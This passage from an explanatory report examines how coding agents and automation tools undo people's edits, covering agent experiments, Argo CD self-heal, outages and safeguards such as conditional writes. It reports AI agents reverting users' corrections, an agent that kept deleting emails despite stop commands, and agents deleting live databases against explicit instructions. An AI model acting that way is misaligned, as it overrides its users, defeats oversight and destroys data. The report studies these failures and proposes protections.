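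The first agent's task passed its tests in 37 percent of trials with overwriting and 73 percent of trials without it. Both tasks passed in 26 percent of trials with overwriting and 55 percent without. Some of this difference could arise because agents overwrite more often when the tasks are harder to combine.

The history itself had a smaller effect on success. On the conflicting tasks, success in both tasks fell from 60 to 53 percent on average across six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools. For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 54 to 50 percent, which could easily be chance. The count of overwrites also measures only changes to the text, so an agent that rewrites a function in a better form counts as removing the old lines, even if the function still does everything it did before.

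Another part of the study suggests that agents work together better when they know the purpose of each other's changes. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked at the same time on conflicting tasks, unaware of each other, their combined work satisfied both tasks in 16 percent of cases. Letting them exchange messages raised this to at most 32 percent. When each agent could also read the other's task, it rose to 56 percent, but the researchers had told the agents in this condition to solve both tasks together, so part of the improvement may come from that instruction.

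An agent could misread an unexplained human edit in the same way. If it knows only that a user changed a line, it may conclude that the user tried to do the agent's task and got it wrong. But a model may give more weight to a person than to another agent, and this experiment cannot show whether it does.

### The missing experiment

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a website that logs people out after 30 minutes. While the agent is working, a colleague changes the limit to 15 minutes because of a new security rule. The edit is correct, but it looks like an error against the agent's written task. This is the situation in which an agent working toward a fixed goal would have the clearest reason to undo a human edit, but no published experiment appears to have tested it.

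Researchers could make the same edit with and without a stated reason, such as a comment that mentions the security rule. An agent that treats edits as disturbances would restore the 30-minute limit equally often in both cases, while one that learns from corrections would restore it less often when it can read the reason.

The test would also need some wrong edits, so that an agent could not do well by keeping every edit. A log of when the agent read the file would help distinguish deliberate reversals from overwrites made with a stale copy. Asking the user about the conflict should count as a good response.

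Ten runs per model would be too few. If agents undid 50 percent of unexplained edits and 30 percent of explained ones, researchers would need about 93 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines a related conflict in newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In 320 runs, the agents added features to projects whose written instructions no longer matched the code. As the title indicates, the agents could follow the outdated instructions over the existing code. The researchers checked whether each choice in the new code followed the instructions, the existing code or neither, and whether the agent pointed out the conflict. The same measures would suit the missing experiment, but here nobody changed the files while the agents were working.

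OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as those that cause data loss. The comparison covers browsing and professional computer work in general, so it does not show how either model handles a user's edits. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra more resistant to prompt injection. This is normally an advantage, but an agent that readily treats input as an attack might dismiss a genuine correction that arrives in an unexpected place, as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

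The closest match to the missing experiment is a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across a user's edits, so during training it had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

This reward and the SWE-Touch score push a model in opposite directions. The reward depends on whether the edit survives, not whether it is right, so a model could earn it by leaving edits alone without learning anything from them. An agent that kept a wrong edit and told the user about the problem would earn OpenAI's reward but fail the SWE-Touch task.

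## Restored settings and lost edits in software in use

Software can undo a person's changes without any AI. Companies that run large websites often use programs that compare the running system with a written description of it and correct any differences. These programs resemble an autopilot more closely than coding agents do, because they are explicitly designed to compare a measurement with a target.

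### Controllers that restore a declared configuration

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers at once, works this way. Its official documentation page *Controllers* explains the idea with a thermostat. An engineer declares a desired state, such as three running copies of a web server. A controller repeatedly compares the current state with the desired one and acts to bring it closer. If one copy crashes, Kubernetes starts another.

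Many teams add a second loop. They keep their declarations in Git, which stores every version of a set of files, and use a tool such as Argo CD to make the running system match those files. Suppose the file in Git asks for three copies of the web server and a rush of visitors overloads them:

1. An engineer changes the number in the running system from three to six by hand.
2. Kubernetes takes six as the new desired state and starts three more copies.
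3. Argo CD detects that the running system differs from Git and sets the number back to three.
4. Kubernetes shuts down three copies while the visitors are still arriving.

The Kubernetes loop treats the engineer's edit as a new setpoint, so the edit appears to work for a few seconds, but the Argo CD loop treats it as a disturbance.

According to Argo CD's documentation page *Automated Sync Policy*, step 3 happens only if the team has turned on a setting called self-heal, which is off by default. With self-heal on, Argo CD waits five seconds by default and then reapplies the declared configuration. With it off, the edit can still disappear if a colleague saves an unrelated change to the files in Git, because Argo CD then applies the new version, which includes the old number of copies. By default, it checks for new versions at least every three minutes.

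Argo CD's loop has no integral action, so its response doesn't grow however often the engineer repeats the change. It restores the same three copies whether the engineer asks for six or 60. Nothing builds up that could cause a jolt when the engineer gives up or switches the tool off. But a pilot pushing against an autopilot gets at least some of the movement they want, whereas Argo CD fully reverses the engineer's change within a few seconds.

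The usual remedy is to change the number in Git. Like dialing a new altitude into an autopilot, this changes the target the loop works toward. If there is no time for that, the engineer can pause automated synchronization, make the change by hand and update Git afterward. An engineer who forgets to update Git will lose the change when synchronization resumes, just as an industrial controller removes an operator's manual adjustment when it returns to automatic with its old setpoint.

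Some emergency repairs also require engineers to pause the automation. Argo CD does not allow a rollback to an earlier version while automated synchronization is on. Teams can manage many similar applications through a higher-level object called an ApplicationSet. Changing the synchronization setting on one of those applications has no effect, so engineers need to follow a separate procedure.

Sometimes the better solution is to leave a quantity out of the declaration. Red Hat's support article *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes a conflict between Argo CD's self-heal and an autoscaler, a program that adjusts the number of running copies of an application to demand. The autoscaler kept at least two copies running, while self-heal kept resetting the number to one. Copies started and stopped in an endless cycle, a kind of force fight with no person involved.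 Argo CD's best-practice guide suggests keeping the number out of Git if an autoscaler should manage it.

### Automation that reversed a manual change

On August 11, 2016, the discussion site Reddit went down for about 90 minutes after one automatic system switched another back on. Reddit's engineers were upgrading ZooKeeper, which held information about the health of their servers. The site's autoscaler relied on that information, so the engineers first turned the autoscaler off by changing its configuration. According to *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, a summary from Brigham Young University, a package manager, which keeps installed software in a specified state, detected the manual change and reversed it. The autoscaler came back on, read the half-migrated data and shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds.

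Educative's *Outage Amplification*, an online engineering lesson, presents the Reddit outage as a conflict between deliberate manual changes and automation. It gives the same length for the outage and says service was degraded for about 90 minutes afterward. The Register (2016) reported that the package manager had switched ZooKeeper back on, but Reddit's infrastructure leader, quoted in the university's summary, said it was the autoscaler.

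The engineers had followed the FAA's advice to pilots to switch the automation off before working by hand. This failed because they had not paused the package manager, which controlled the switch. The package manager reversed their change because somebody had made it by hand. The change was a planned precaution, but an emergency fix to the same setting would presumably have been reversed too.

Changing the declaration is not always safe either. Facebook (2010) described its worst outage in more than four years, which began when staff changed the stored master copy of a configuration value. An automated system checked temporary copies and replaced any invalid values from the master. It treated the new master value as invalid, so every client program that read the value tried to fix it, but none could succeed because the replacement came from the same master copy. Facebook's engineers had designed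 the system for faults in the temporary copies, which can be fixed by replacing the bad value.

*When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline* (Barros and Henschel, 2023) describes an outage at the physics laboratory CERN that began with a small configuration change. In their slides (USENIX, 2023), Barros and Henschel recommend being able to pause automation when necessary. They also recommend previewing the effect of a configuration change before applying it, because reviewing the text of the change is not enough.

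People had to step in to resolve 75 percent of 189 software incidents involving automation, according to slides from a later talk that USENIX (2024) also published. This figure probably overstates how often automation needs human help, because engineers have little reason to write a report when a system repairs itself.

### Three ways a coding agent can undo an edit

A coding agent can put old text back even though nobody has programmed it to restore a declared version. This has three likely causes, and each needs a different remedy.

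| Cause | Did the agent have the edit when it wrote? | What could prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stale copy | No, it last read the file before the edit | Rereading the file before writing |
| Two writers saving at once | No, the two saves overlapped | Merging the changes, or refusing the second save |
| Deliberate restoration | Yes, and it judged the edit wrong | Explaining the edit, or blocking the write |

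Database engineers call the second cause the lost-update problem. Two writers start from the same version, each saves a full copy, and the later save replaces the earlier one. The same kind of loss can happen over a longer period when an agent reads a file at the start of a session and writes to it an hour later from its stale copy.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported lost edits in several threads on its forum. In *Need guidance on how to handle manual changes to files*, a user of Claude 3.7 describes correcting the agent's code by hand before accepting it, then finding that the agent's later edits restored the old code. A reply explains that manual changes are not part of the chat session, so the agent usually doesn't know about them. The suggested workaround was to tell the agent to reread the files. The user later noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet detected manual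 changes without a reminder. All of this is well explained by the agent working from an outdated copy of the file.

That explanation does not fully account for a later thread, *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*. For months, the agent had often reversed a user's spelling and code corrections at the next request. Cursor replied that this was a known issue: the agent already receives a list of the user's manual edits between requests, with an instruction to leave some of them alone, but sometimes overwrites them anyway.

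An agent in this position has the edit in its record when it writes. It may have judged the edit wrong, or it may have copied the older text by mistake, since that is also still in the record. Cursor suggested selecting a specific model instead of using the automatic choice, because the behavior was noticeably different. That suggests the model affects how often edits disappear, but it doesn't explain why they disappear.

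Another user in the same thread reported losing code without making a new request. The user let the agent change a file, accepted the change, edited one line by hand and saved. Earlier corrections then disappeared, and some write operations failed or hung. Because the agent had no new task, the cause is more likely a fault in how the editor saved the file, possibly two processes writing to it at once, than an action by the model.

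In *Annoying agent behavior*, one user says the agent reverts small changes, such as a new configuration value or file path, unless told not to. A second says this happens every time, and a third has seen it only occasionally. The second user also edits the agent's written plan before telling it to start, and finds the agent ignores the edits. A plan is close to a setpoint, so correcting it ought to work. Instead, the user has to request the change in the chat, perhaps because the agent works from the version of the plan in its record.

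The threads therefore support a stale copy as one cause of lost edits, and a saving conflict is a plausible second cause. No thread clearly shows an agent deliberately undoing a user's edit, because nobody posted the agent's reasoning at the moment it removed one. Agents are capable of this, since in SWE-Touch they often removed a simulated user's wrong code after reading it. The posts also can't show how common these problems are, because users whose edits survive have no reason to start a thread.

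### How often people correct coding agents

Session logs give a better idea of how often people correct coding agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs from developers who chose to record their work in public projects. The dataset was first released in April 2026, and by September it covered almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts.

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, where a turn is one user prompt and the agent's response. In another 45.7 percent of turns, users pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

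Users interrupt disproportionately often when the agent has finished its plan and asks to begin. This was the agent's last action in 14.7 percent of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1 percent of all its actions. Users apparently prefer to correct a plan before the agent has changed any files. Other interruptions come later, as when a user asked for an update to a project's introductory file and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

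Baumann and colleagues also traced the lines of code that agents wrote, leaving out sessions in which people wrote all the code they saved.

| What happened to lines the agent wrote | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| The user kept them in the saved version | 59.4% |
| The agent replaced them itself | 8.1% |
| The user changed them directly | about 2.7% |
| The user left them out of the saved version | 29.8% |

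On this measure, people rarely rewrite an agent's lines by hand. They mostly discard its code or tell it what to change. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that most real sessions contained file changes attributed to the user, because a session counts if the user changes a single line, even if the agent never wrote that line.

Baumann and colleagues counted corrections by people, but not how often agents reversed them. Their data could help measure these reversals, since they replayed the agents' edits in order and recorded where each line came from. However, they warn that the records may be inconsistent when a person and an agent change the same file at the same time, which is when lost updates occur.

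The other figures also have limitations. The logs record interruptions directly, but a language model classified the pushback, and the researchers advise against taking such labels at face value. The developers were early adopters of a new recording tool, and about 16 percent of sessions came from the tool maker's own project. Sessions in which a user abandoned all of the agent's work may be missing. Between April and September, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of agent-written lines that users kept rose from 44.3 to 59.4 percent. Better agents and the new projects may each explain some of that rise.

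### Stop commands that did not work

An interruption helps only if it takes effect in time. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly documented failures involving AI systems and people. In 42 cases, about 6 percent, somebody recognized a problem and tried to stop the system, override it or pass the task to a person, but did not regain control. The sample includes only failures that journalists and databases recorded, so this percentage doesn't measure how often stop commands fail in everyday use.

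One of the 42 involved OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a person's accounts. A director of alignment at Meta watched it start deleting emails from a Gmail inbox and repeatedly sent stop commands from a phone, but the agent did not stop. The director had to get to a computer to end the program. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Wang and colleagues based this account partly on the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents. The account does not establish whether the stop commands reached the model. They may have arrived too late, or the model may have received them and continued. A stop command sent as a message is a new instruction that the agent has to read and follow. Ending the program does not depend on the agent, so it is closer to a pilot's disconnect button.

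Software can also override limits that users set in advance. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Wang and colleagues write that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against other requests, so it can still violate the prohibition.

People may not have time to use even a reliable stop button. In another incident, an agent running in Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues put this in a separate category, for failures that people could see but had no real chance to stop. Of its 60 incidents, 54 involved systems acting with high autonomy.

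The taxonomy also lists a case from an Australian telecommunications company as a failed attempt to stop an agent. According to Wang and colleagues, a bot kept sending technicians to customers by mistake despite staff attempts to stop it, but the original account in the AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020) does not describe a bot that ignored a command.

The company introduced the bot in early 2018 to handle every network fault. It could repair a fault remotely, send a technician or refer the case to a human operator, but it sent technicians far too often. The automation team found the flaw but could only route every case through the bot or none. Switching it off would have required the staff who used to handle faults, and the company had already let them go. The company kept the bot running while a separate project spent more than a year fixing it. The total cost was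 allegedly around $11 million.

This account comes from one writer, who reports seeing the events up close but does not name the company. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 194* lists no other report and says only that the team was "allegedly" unable to stop the bot. If the account is right, the obstacle was not resistance from the bot but that the company had made switching it off too disruptive, much as an out-of-trim stabilizer makes it dangerous to disengage an autopilot. Besides a working off switch, the company would have needed people to take over, or a way to send them only some of the faults.

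### Ways to protect a person's edits

The simplest protection against a stale copy is for the agent to reread a file just before writing to it. This leaves a short gap. If the agent reads the file at 10:00:00 and writes to it at 10:00:02, a change the user saves at 10:00:01 is still lost. A conditional write closes this gap. The program that saves the file checks whether the file has changed since the agent read it, and rejects the write if it has. The agent then has to read the new version and try again.

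A program has to check for newer changes and write its own in a single step. In October 2025, a check made too early contributed to a large outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Automatic programs there applied plans that listed the network addresses of a major database service. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one program was so slow that its check for newer plans was out of date by the time it acted, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. A second program then deleted the old plan during clean-up, which removed all the service's addresses for one region, and operators had to repair the system by hand. In this case a program overwrote another program's work, but an agent that checks a file and then spends a minute composing its answer could overwrite a person's edit in the same way.

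Shared editors record each change as a small operation, such as inserting a word at a particular place, and merge everyone's operations instead of saving the whole file. Many store the document as a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which makes every copy end up the same whatever order the operations arrive in. If a user changes a time limit from 30 to 15 minutes while an agent adds a paragraph further down, the merged file contains both changes.

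Merging does not guarantee a sensible result. If the user replaces 30 with 15 while the agent replaces it with 45, a system that merges edits character by character could keep both insertions and produce 1545. If the user renames a function while the agent writes new code that uses the old name, the merge will preserve both changes but the program will fail. Merging also cannot stop an agent from deliberately reversing the user's edit, because deleting the user's line is a valid operation.

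Developers also give the model written instructions about users' edits. In its forum reply, Cursor paraphrased its instruction as "if the user reverted it, leave it as is". It called this a guideline for the model, not a hard rule, and said it could not give a date for a fix. In the meantime, it advised users to begin their next request by naming the edit and asking the agent to keep it and build on it. Taken literally, the paraphrase covers a user who has removed the agent's change but not one who has corrected the spelling in a sentence the agent wrote, though the full instruction may be broader.

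An agent told to leave other people's changes alone must also be able to identify them. A list of the user's edits helps it do so, although having the edit history did not make agents more careful in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment. Training such as OpenAI's reward for not reverting edits may make a model more likely to leave them alone, but the model still decides each time.

A hard rule has to be part of the software around the model. Kubernetes controllers, for example, use labels to identify the objects each one manages, so that one controller doesn't delete what another has created. A coding tool could record which lines the user has changed and refuse any write that alters them without the user's approval. But users also ask agents to change those lines. A user who corrects one error message and then asks the agent to translate all the messages into French would have to approve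 the change to that line, or the tool would leave it in English.
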